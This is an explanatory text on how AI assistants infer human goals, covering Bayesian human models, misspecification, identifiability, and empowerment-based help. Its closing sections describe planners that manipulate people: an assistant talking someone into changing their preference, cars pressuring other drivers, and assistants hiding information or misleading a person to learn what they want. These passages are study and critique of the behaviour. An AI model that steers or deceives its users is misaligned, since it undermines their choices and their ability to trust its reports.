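| Structures that match the goal (%) | Low shape wanted 30% of the time | Low shape wanted 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot | 100 | 100 |
| Pedagogic person, literal robot | 70 | 90 |
| Literal person, literal robot | 70 | 90 |
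| Literal person, pragmatic robot | 65 | 55 |

In the first column, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than one person in seven signals. In the second, it is better only if more than seven in nine do, because misreading the many people who want the tall shape does more damage.

Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of tiles in three colors, where each color was either safe or penalized. Some earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would be added to their own. These people tended to visit several safe colors or loop over them. The robot had to infer which of the eight combinations of safe and penalized colors applied. As the theorem suggests, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More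 surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, although this difference wasn't significant.

Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description for only 70% of the people asked to teach. In a simulation of this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

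Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions don't guarantee better inference. A kitchen version of their example has three tea drinkers and six coffee drinkers. Two of the tea drinkers step left and one stands still, while two of the coffee drinkers stand still and four step right. A robot whose model has exactly these frequencies learns nothing from seeing someone stand still, since a third of each group does it. A robot with a worse model, in which two thirds of coffee drinkers stand still, guesses coffee and is right about two of the three people who stand still. This happens only because both robots start with equal probabilities for tea and coffee, although coffee is twice as common. With the right starting probabilities, the robot with the accurate model would make the same guess with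 the same confidence.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, whether or not the human model is accurate, and so give people more control over the outcome. They also argue that these robots avoid some of the overconfidence of literal ones. The block example supports the point about control. A person who wants the low shape can't get it from the literal robot, while a person misread by the pragmatic robot can learn to start on top next time. But this doesn't answer Milli and Dragan's question, because a robot can be easier to steer and still be wrong more often with people who haven't learned how. Average error probably matters more for an assistant that meets each person once, whereas one that works with the same person every day can benefit from a convention if the two develop one.

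### Learning a convention over repeated rounds

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how that could happen. In each round, the person sees their current preference and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward, but the assistant doesn't find out what reward another response would have produced. The preference can change from round to round, as when someone wants a different drink each morning.

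They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the team with the best fixed pair of policies anyone could have chosen with hindsight:

α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward the team earned)

The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the best pair's reward that the team has to match. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

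Even a small game, with ten preferences and five actions for each player, has about 30 billion pairs of policies, too many to try them all. The paper simplifies the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs one of the person's actions with the assistant's response, and the person picks the item that best suits their current preference. The larger the menu, the less another item usually adds. This property, called *submodularity*, allows fast algorithms to find a menu at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as good as the best one.

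The two players also have to arrive at the same menu without a coordinator. In the proposed scheme, the person's algorithm works out a joint plan, follows its own half and rarely changes the plan. The assistant separately learns which response works best after each of the person's actions, and adapts quickly when the plan changes. With α at 63%, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code for communicating a new policy through a sequence of the person's actions, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. No method can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

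Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% with regret that stays manageable as the game grows, unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt. Like the PSPACE result for hidden-goal MDPs, this limit applies only to the worst case.

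The guarantees assume that the person runs the prescribed algorithm, which people don't do when they ask for a drink. The assumptions about the assistant are more realistic, since it needs only its own list of actions and the rewards it observes, and it can use any learning method that adapts well enough to changes. Each round is a single exchange, so the results don't yet extend to a long task with one fixed goal, such as building a house. The sequence of preferences also can't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, which excludes a person who comes to prefer whatever the assistant keeps serving.

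## How goal inference goes wrong and how to detect it

Bayes' rule produces probabilities over goals whether or not its assumptions hold. If the model of the person is wrong, the true goal isn't on the list, or the person doesn't yet know what they want, the probabilities still add up to one, and one of them can be high enough for the assistant to act. The assistant can't detect these errors from the probabilities alone, so its builder has to look for other signs.

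### A human model that is slightly wrong

Suppose that coffee drinkers in the kitchen step left half the time, perhaps because the biscuits are there, but the probability in the human model is still 30%. Each left step should multiply the odds of tea by 8/5, but the assistant multiplies them by 8/3. After two left steps, it assigns tea a probability of 0.914 instead of the correct 0.793. It therefore fetches tea, expecting a reward of about 8.3. The correct expected reward for fetching tea is 5.87, which is less than the 7 for asking.

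Many errors of this kind do no harm. If coffee drinkers stepped left 40% of the time, the correct probability after two left steps would be 0.857, and fetching would still be the better choice. An error lowers the reward only when it shifts the belief enough to change which action looks best.

The error shows up in the first steps, 68% of which go left when the model predicts 60%. A few hundred visits are enough to notice the difference but not to explain it, because 68% would also go left if the human model were right and 76% of visitors wanted tea. Pairs of steps hardly help, because two left steps in a row would occur in 48% of visits if the human model is wrong and 51% if the share of tea drinkers is. Recording which drink people end up with distinguishes the two explanations much faster, because the builder can then count the steps of coffee drinkers alone and correct the 0.3 probability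 that they step left.

In richer settings, nobody can check every number in the human model, so it matters how much small errors in it can distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one for an assistant that picks the single reward function under which the observed actions are most likely.

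The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a joystick. However small the permitted error in the human model, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within it for every situation and every goal, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs this person after the data are collected, changing their behavior only at the exact actions observed to make those actions extremely likely under one particular goal. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to behave like this.

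The encouraging result rules out such people with a smoothness condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some part of the reward grows, it must not become attractive again as that part grows further. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behavior and the human model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the reward. Halving D halves the limit on the error, but not necessarily the error itself. A better model can still do worse in a particular case, as in Milli and Dragan's example of the person who stands still.

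Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for two common biases, but the limits are loose. For people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions, the limit is 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the size of the misjudgment, where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 800, so even a misjudgment of 0.01 gives a limit of 8, which guarantees very little.

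Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip and others who cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a pad, the assistant had to infer the pad's position. They simulated players who underestimated the thrust they needed and others who were still learning. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with D, without sudden jumps.

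They then recorded ten real players, who tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten and shifted the assistant's human model step by step from near-perfect play toward this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model shifted. But the test used the imitation in place of the real players, so it left out differences between individuals, and every step moved the model directly toward the behavior it was tested on. Someone who builds a human model by adding one plausible bias at a time can't be sure that each addition brings it closer to how people behave.

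### Behavior that fits more than one goal

Hong and colleagues assume that enough data would single out the true reward. *Identifiability* is the question of whether any amount of observed behavior could do so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone couldn't single out the reward if the assistant has to learn both what people want and how they pursue it.

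1. A person's behavior comes from a reward function and a *planner*, meaning the procedure, with all its biases, that turns wants into actions. Assume that the assistant already knows the behavior perfectly, so that more observation would add nothing.
2. For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior from that reward. One that ignores the reward and always acts as the person does will work. Behavior alone therefore excludes no reward function.
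3. A preference for simple explanations, as in Occam's razor, doesn't exclude the absurd ones. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Another is that the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do. A short program can build either from the behavior itself, and any true explanation also contains the behavior, so the absurd explanations are close to the simplest available.
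4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged. Someone who wants tea and pursues it sensibly acts exactly like someone who hates tea and always does the opposite of what would serve them. The second description is longer than the first only by the few symbols needed to reverse the signs.
5. The explanation that people would accept is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

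Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. That length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They therefore restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short.

The fifth step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include such details. People also disagree about which behavior is rational, so an account that satisfies one culture or person may not satisfy another. Even if the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify the true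 goal, because by the fourth step the true goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

An assistant can't rule out the reversed explanation by watching the person in more situations. That would help if the person were perfectly rational, because different situations reveal different parts of the reward. But here the assistant assumes nothing about how the person plans, so every new action fits the reversed explanation as well as the true one.

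People nevertheless infer each other's wants, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. A hidden-goal MDP contains such an assumption in its human model. In the Boltzmann formula, for instance, reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves the probabilities of a one-step choice unchanged, so a builder who requires β to be positive is assuming that people tend to pursue what they want.

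The argument is therefore most serious for systems that try to learn the human model and the goals together from unlabeled behavior. Hong and colleagues mention researchers who tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge. Labels help, but they also involve an assumption. Recording that someone "wanted tea" because they drank it assumes that people usually drink what they want.

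Later theoretical work examines which goals remain indistinguishable once the builder has chosen a human model, and whether the difference matters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) look for the exact conditions under which each standard human model tolerates errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes such errors together with the goals that cannot be distinguished from behavior.

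Some differences between reward functions are harmless even though behavior can't settle them. Doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change anyone's order of preference. Behavior also can't reveal a bonus of 3 for arriving at the left cupboard if the person loses 3 on leaving it or finishing there, because the total for every complete trip stays the same. An assistant that wrongly includes the bonus still makes the right plans in this kitchen. But if it has attached the bonus to the action of stepping left from the middle of the room, and someone then moves the cupboard, it will assign value to stepping toward a bare wall. Hong and colleagues give a related reason for measuring errors in the reward itself, which is that for any small error, somebody could design a new environment that makes it large.

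Builders can test for this problem by running the inference twice on the same data with different starting probabilities. If the two resulting beliefs are still far apart after plenty of evidence, the starting probabilities determine which goal the system favors. The inference ceiling in the block-building example is a milder case because, although one action leaves two goals open, later actions could distinguish them. If no action could distinguish the goals, the remedy is to ask the person or choose something acceptable under all the remaining goals.

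### When the true goal is not on the list

An assistant can also become confident in the wrong goal because the right one is not among its candidates. Suppose the person in the kitchen wants neither drink and is going to open the window. The human model gives a step toward the window a probability of only 0.02 if the person wants tea and 0.01 if they want coffee, so each step doubles the odds of tea. After three steps, the probability of tea is 0.92 and the assistant fetches tea.

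Both goals explain the three steps very poorly. Under the assistant's beliefs, the chance of seeing those steps was about five in a million. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one divides by that number, so the result only compares the two goals and no longer shows how poorly both fit.

The simplest remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis with a vague human model. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.05 and assigns equal probability to steps left, right and toward the window. One step toward the window raises its probability to 0.52, and three raise it above 0.99. Adding it does little harm when the list of goals is complete. After two steps left, the probability of tea is 0.90, compared with 0.914 without the extra hypothesis, and the assistant still fetches.

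*Confidence-aware prediction*, a method from robot motion planning, infers the rationality parameter β along with the goal. Suppose the assistant starts with β equally likely to be 2 (a purposeful person) or 0 (random steps), and the person goes left, left and right. An assistant that fixed β at 2 would be 99% sure of tea. A purposeful person is unlikely to zigzag, so an assistant that infers β lowers the probability that β is 2 to about 8% and is only 63% sure of tea. A robot moving near people can respond to a low β by expecting them anywhere and keeping its distance.

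However, a low β means only that the listed goals predict the person's actions poorly. The person may have an unlisted goal, or may have a listed one but be wrong about where things are in the kitchen. The assistant's belief also moves back toward its starting probabilities, so if tea started at 0.9, the assistant would fetch tea for the person at the window. If it also had a "none of these" hypothesis, it could instead ask an open question such as "what are you looking for?", or have a language model suggest goals to add.

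*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen when the true goal is missing from a robot's list of candidates. In a simulated grid, heavy blocks surround a person, and only the robot can push them aside, but it can't see where the person wants to go. When the robot had two candidate goals, one of them correct, the person always got there. When the correct one was missing and the person started in the center, success fell to 55%. In the failures, the robot pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the robot no further evidence, and neither did anything useful until time ran out after 1,000 steps.

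It is therefore a warning sign when a person stops acting beside something the assistant has just moved. The robot in this experiment could not detect this because it inferred the person's goal only from their movements.

### People with biases

A biased person can reject good advice, and an assistant that doesn't know about the bias will attribute the rejection to the person's goal. Suppose a travel assistant suggests a museum, and the person is equally likely to enjoy museums or not. People who would enjoy it accept nine times in ten, and the others one time in ten. After a rejection, the probability that the person enjoys museums falls to 0.10. Now suppose the museum is far from the person's current route, and half of all people refuse to consider anything that far away, whether or not they would enjoy it. If the assistant allows for this, the probability falls only to 0.37. Suggesting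 a museum on the route would help the assistant tell whether the person dislikes museums or won't consider distant places.

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that infers a person's goals and biases together, treating both as hidden state. The assistant acts by making suggestions. It models the person as first picking an action by Boltzmann choice, then switching to the suggestion with a probability that depends on how much better the suggestion looks. The planner is a tree search that samples a new combination of goal and bias for each simulated future, so its estimates include the value of advice that would reveal the person's goal or biases.

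In one test, assistants helped simulated travelers plan a day trip from 100 attractions. About half of the travelers refused to consider adding any attraction more than 500 meters from their current route. From the eleventh interaction on, the assistant that inferred whether a traveler had this bias did significantly better than one that assumed nobody had it and one that assumed everybody did.

In the second test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. They earned an average of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice, close to the 187.6 earned by a machine that knew the true rewards and made all the decisions. A system that first learned the rewards and then took over earned 165.6 at best. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to people's ability to ignore it when it is bad, whereas a system's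 bad actions take effect directly.

We can learn little from these results about errors in the human model, because the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the assistant used. The only mismatch was in the possible rewards, which the assistant's sample could not fully cover. A kind of bias that the model left out would again look like an odd goal.

Forgetting is another bias that can make sensible people look irrational. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who acts well on what they remember but loses memories at an unknown rate. The simulated person has to look at an object in one room, walk down a corridor and choose the branch with the matching object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. When θ is 0, the person looks once and goes straight to the correct branch. At 0.4, they look longer before leaving.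 At 0.7, they sometimes turn back to check, and at 1 they guess without looking.

An assistant that treated turning back as evidence about the goal would badly misjudge the goal, but one that models forgetting can use it to estimate the person's forgetting rate, θ. Zhu and colleagues keep a sample of possible forgetting rates and, for each rate, a sample of what the person might now remember. The average error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, rates of 0.4 and 0.6 remained hard to tell apart for a while because they lead to similar behavior.

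They then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen, or suggest a move, which carried a larger penalty than a reminder. It mostly left people with good memories alone and reminded moderately forgetful ones just before they had to choose. When people forgot almost at once, it told them which way to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder too. The assistant had access to the right branch throughout, so the experiment tests whether it can infer memory and belief, but not goals. They also gave the assistant the correct formula for forgetting, which nobody has for a real person.

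### People who don't yet know what they want

Every method so far assumes the person knows the goal. But someone who has never tried a drink can't know whether they like it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this situation with a *bandit problem*, a series of choices among options whose average rewards are unknown at first. In each round, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one they get, and the person finds out how good it was. The robot sees the requests but never the rewards.

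If people know what they like and only make occasional mistakes, the robot can provide whatever they have requested most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however long the process continues. If people are still learning what they like, the same rule can make a mistake permanent. Suppose someone knows that tea is worth 0.5 to them but doesn't know that a new coffee would be worth 1 four times in five and nothing otherwise. If the first cup is bad, a person who goes by experience returns to tea. They never find out that the coffee is usually better, and the robot infers from their requests that they prefer tea.

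Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this trap if the person most often asks for the option that has been best on average so far. The robot has to provide every option occasionally, less and less often over time, and otherwise provide the most requested one. Such a robot also influences what the person asks for, which is a separate problem.

The researchers simulated five ways of learning, each with four options and 50 rounds. For three of them, an assistant that assumed the person already knew the rewards had a worse estimate after watching five choices than before. A poor learner could be the easiest to help. One simulated person repeated a choice after a reward and otherwise switched at random. Alone, this person would never stop making mistakes, but the assistant could tell from each request whether the last choice had been rewarded. In theory, the pair can do as well as the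 best possible learner.

A person may also have no preference to infer, because they can't compare the options. For example, someone might be unable to rank a job near family against a more interesting one abroad. If an assistant forces a choice, the person may pick at random and reverse the choice next time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that this makes the person look less than fully rational to the assistant. An assistant that infers β from such answers would lower it, and might then discount clear preferences about other things. Training data for chatbots often has the same defect, because people must say which of two answers is better. Allowing the answer "I can't compare these" would remove the false signal, but the planner would then need a way to act on incomplete preferences.

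### Checking a planner before trusting it

The easiest check is to test the human model on behavior that wasn't used to build it. The builder takes recordings of people whose goals are known and scores the model by the average of −log π(s, g, u), which is lower when the model gave higher probabilities to what people did. For the coffee drinkers who step left half the time, the old model scores 0.78 and the corrected one 0.69. The test recordings should come from other people and, if possible, other rooms, because a model can overfit to one household's habits. A good score on single actions isn't enough, because small errors can accumulate, as they did for the imitation models that Laidlaw and colleagues compared.

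*Calibration* tests the assistant's beliefs about goals directly. When the assistant gives a goal a probability of about 0.9, that goal should be right about nine times in ten. In the kitchen with the faulty model, the assistant reports 0.914 after two left steps but is right only 79% of the time, a gap that would show clearly in a hundred such visits. The builder has to find out what people wanted before the assistant acts, since someone who receives tea may drink it out of politeness. It also helps to separate the results by group of people and kind of request, because overconfidence in one can cancel out underconfidence in another when the results are pooled. An assistant that always reports the starting probability of 0.6 can be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything, so calibration should be used alongside the prediction score, not in place of it.

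To detect when the person's goal is missing from the list, the builder can log the probability the assistant gave to each observation before seeing it, which is the denominator in the update. A run of very low values means that no listed goal explains the person's behavior well. The builder can also test the assistant by deleting the true goal from the list and checking whether "none of these" becomes likely before the assistant does something hard to undo.

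A fourth check is to train the assistant with one simulated person and test it with a different kind. The assistant should still be of some use to the second. Chan and colleagues did this for their bandit, and the table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward over 50 rounds compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant trained with the same kind of person | Trained with someone who usually picks the best option so far | Trained with a near-optimal learner | Trained with someone who already knows the rewards |
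|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a reward, otherwise switches | 3.75 | 0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Picks options as often as they seem likely to be best | 0.60 | 0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Favors promising options that are still uncertain | 2.43 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Already knows the rewards | 1.46 | 0.24 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

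Each assistant nearly always helped the person it trained with (first column), but an assistant that expects people to know what they want left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than no assistant (last column). The researchers would have missed this harm if they had tested each assistant only with the person it trained with. The most robust assistant trained with a person who usually picks the option that has done best so far. It helped everyone except the near-optimal learner, whom no version helped. A builder who can't tell which human model is right could choose the assistant whose worst result in the table is least bad.

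The builder invented all the simulated people in such a table, so the final check is a trial with real people. The trial should include one condition without any assistant and one with a simple pipeline, since an assistant can look helpful merely because the task was easy. Participants should bring their own goals where possible, because a trial that only uses goals from the assistant's list can't show that the list is incomplete. The trial should also last long enough for people to adapt to the assistant, or the results will cover only their first encounter with it.

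### Helping without inferring a goal

Du and colleagues propose avoiding the inference altogether. Their assistant tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actions can affect what happens. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of the person's actions A and the state S they lead to:

E(s) = max [H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)]

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. The first term is large when the person can reach many different states. The second term subtracts variation the person doesn't control. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in the given time.

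In one example, a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person to fit through, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. The robot opens B and C. Opening A and D as well wouldn't increase the person's empowerment, because neither lets them reach anywhere new. Because the robot doesn't need a list of possible goals, it can't make the mistake of omitting the person's actual goal from one.

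In the grid with the heavy blocks, the empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial, but the person took longer to reach the goal than with a goal-inferring robot that had a short, correct list of possible goals.

| Assistant | Goal reached from a corner (%) | Steps | Goal reached from the center (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, two candidates including the right one | 100 | 4.35 | 100 | 2.57 |
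| Infers the goal, two candidates, right one missing | 92 | 4.51 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, every space a candidate | 90 | 4.35 | 50 | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100 | 5.24 | 100 | 4.8 |

The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes the robots that often failed look better than they should. The third row also shows that listing every possible goal doesn't solve the problem of a missing one. The right goal was always on that robot's list, but the robot remained so uncertain that it sometimes blocked that goal anyway. This was partly due to how the robot acted on its belief, because a planner that gave enough weight to the damage from blocking a possible goal might have kept the spaces clear.

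Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander alongside an automatic copilot. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they instead simulated ten random sequences of actions from each position and measured how widely the final positions were spread. Adding a small bonus for this spread to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. The copilot learned to slow and steady the craft without anyone telling it to, although some players noticed that they had less control over sideways movement. Players agreed significantly more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

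The result is weaker evidence for doing without goals than it may appear. During training, both copilots also earned reward for landing at the right place, though they couldn't see where it was, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a goal-based reward. Neither copilot kept an explicit belief over landing sites. The substitute measure also omits the second term of the formula, so in a game with strong random winds it would reward the copilot for letting the craft drift, which spreads the final positions just as control does.

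Empowerment has a more basic limitation: it counts every reachable state equally. In the kitchen, an assistant that maximized it would clear the floor and open both cupboards, and might also open the drawers and the oven. It wouldn't bring the person tea, because that is useful only to someone who wants tea. Du and colleagues accept that inferring the goal is better when the list is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two approaches. In their failed trials, the person was standing next to a block that covered the goal, so switching to empowerment then would have moved the block away. The assistant could use a "none of these" hypothesis to decide when to switch. It would pursue a listed goal as long as one explained the person's behavior, and otherwise stop guessing and keep the person's options open.

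## When the planner can change what the person wants or does

An assistant can infer a person's goal correctly and still serve them badly, if changing the person earns more reward than helping them. The argument takes three steps:

1. The planner's transition function includes the person's responses, because the modeller folded the person into the environment.
2. The planner compares actions by everything that follows from them through that function, including what the person does next.
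3. If steering the person leads to a higher reward than leaving them alone, the planner will steer them, whether or not anyone intended this.

Suppose the person in the kitchen wants tea. A cup of tea is worth 10 to them, but the effort of making it lowers the reward by 4. Coffee is already in the pot and takes no effort. It is worth 10 to someone who wants coffee and 2 to someone who wants tea. The assistant can also talk the person into wanting coffee, which lowers the reward by 1.

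| Plan | Reward by the goal they end with | Reward by the goal they began with |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Serve coffee without a word | 2 | 2 |
| Talk them into coffee, then serve it | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

If the score depends on the final goal, the best plan is to try persuasion as long as it works more than a quarter of the time, because after a failed attempt the assistant can still make tea, for a total of 5. If the score depends on the initial goal, the best plan is to make tea.

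An assistant can influence a person's behavior, beliefs or goal. Standing in front of the coffee changes what the person does, saying the tea has run out changes what they believe, and praising the coffee may change what they want. A hidden-goal MDP allows influence on behavior, and also on beliefs if the modeller includes them in the state. In both cases, the person's goal still provides a standard for judging the result, but influence on the goal changes that standard.

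### Guiding people toward a better plan

Changing someone's behavior can be a way of helping them. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot's sensor has a clear view when the robot faces the door, but a person who doesn't know this may prefer the robot to have its back to the door. If the two turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

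The hidden variable is the person's *adaptability*, α, the probability that they switch to the robot's way of doing the task. The robot considers five values from 0 to 1, initially equally likely, so it expects the person to switch with probability 0.5. Each time the person sticks to their own way, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales. The expected probability of a switch falls to 0.25 after one refusal and about 0.17 after two. The robot keeps turning the table its way until it is confident that the person won't switch, and then switches to the person's way.

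The model assumes that people respond to the last three steps. In a pilot study with a memory of only one step, the person and the robot sometimes switched at the same moment. When people then went back to their original choice, the robot mistook this for adapting. This happened in 23% of cases.

In the main experiment, which ran online, 69 people clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The instructions made the worse arrangement look closer, and the researchers left out anyone who preferred the better one from the start. One robot followed the adaptive policy, and another always insisted on the better arrangement. A third used *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference.

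With the adaptive robot, 57% of participants ended up using the better arrangement, compared with 26% after cross-training. Participants rated the adaptive robot more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). They rated it no less trustworthy than the cross-trained robot. Their satisfaction did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the insistent one.

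This can reasonably be called help, because both partners want the table out of the room, the robot has information the person lacks, and it gives in to anyone who insists. A robot that only learned and followed the person's preference would often have stayed with the worse plan. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, 2017) argues more generally that robots should consider the quality of people's decisions and actively guide them. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to robots that a person partly steers, and accepts that the guidance will sometimes go against the person's preference.

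The researchers decided in advance which arrangement was better. If someone preferred the other one because of a sore shoulder, the robot would treat their refusal as a sign of low adaptability, not as a reason to reconsider. People's trust in the robot doesn't show that its guidance was good, since people can trust a robot that steers them badly. The robot also never explained its choice, and some participants guessed that it couldn't move backwards. Telling them about the sensor would have let them judge the reason themselves.

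### Influencing other drivers

A self-driving car shares no task with the other drivers on the road, so its influence on them is harder to describe as help. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) observe in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that such cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way, which made the cars defensive and hard to interpret. Their planner assumes the other driver plans well for a reward of their own, predicts how that driver would respond to each of the car's possible actions, and chooses the car's action accordingly.

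The resulting car merges in front of a human driver because it predicts that they will brake. At a four-way stop, it backs up a little because it predicts that the other driver will then go first. Sadigh and colleagues also show that the car can make someone slow down, speed up or change lanes. The same method can therefore be used to help the other driver or take advantage of them, depending on the reward.

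*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses this kind of planning to arrange traffic more efficiently, and acknowledges that optimizing the car's reward can implicitly manipulate the human driver. The book chapter *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* notes that human drivers do something similar when they nudge into a lane to make others slow down, and gives safer traffic as the aim. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that such planners are making cars more aggressive, and proposes adding a courtesy term to what the car optimizes. Without that term, the car loses no reward when it delays another driver by making them brake.

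### When a helpful assistant hides information

An assistant that fully shares a person's goal sometimes still has reason to hide information from them, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In these games, the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the person more information. One signal is more informative than another if the person could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the first from the second.

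Often the best assistant reveals as much as it can, including its own failures. In one example, it installs software on a machine where error logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person is better off not running it. With a log, they can run it only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore switches logging on.

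The best assistant may hide information if it knows something the person doesn't and can't tell them. Suppose the person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of their software. It can remove versions from the list but can't add a note, so it removes the incompatible ones. Each removal hides information when considered alone, but a person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than by single actions. The assistant would also have no need to hide anything if communication were unlimited and took no time or effort, but real messages take time to read and people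 can misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. For example, someone choosing between two computers for a job might care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and only slightly about the make of its ordinary processor. If neither computer is built for graphics processors, their choice reveals only the minor preference. The assistant can learn the major preference by making one computer look as though it is, and then use what it learned when it later chooses for the person. This works by misleading the person, and it becomes unnecessary if the person and the assistant can communicate freely.

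The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so its expected value is 4. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the results are:

| What the assistant shows | Value of the better setting | Probability of choosing it | Expected reward |
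|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 on average | 0.982 | 3.93 |
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 0.731 or 0.999 | 3.86 |

The summary wins by a small margin, but the reason depends heavily on the human model. Under the Boltzmann formula, a person whose manual clearly names the better setting still picks the worse one 27% of the time when the two differ by only 1, which few people would do. A long manual may well confuse readers, as Emmons and colleagues suggest, but the formula doesn't account for length. An assistant with this human model could withhold information to prevent mistakes that people wouldn't make.

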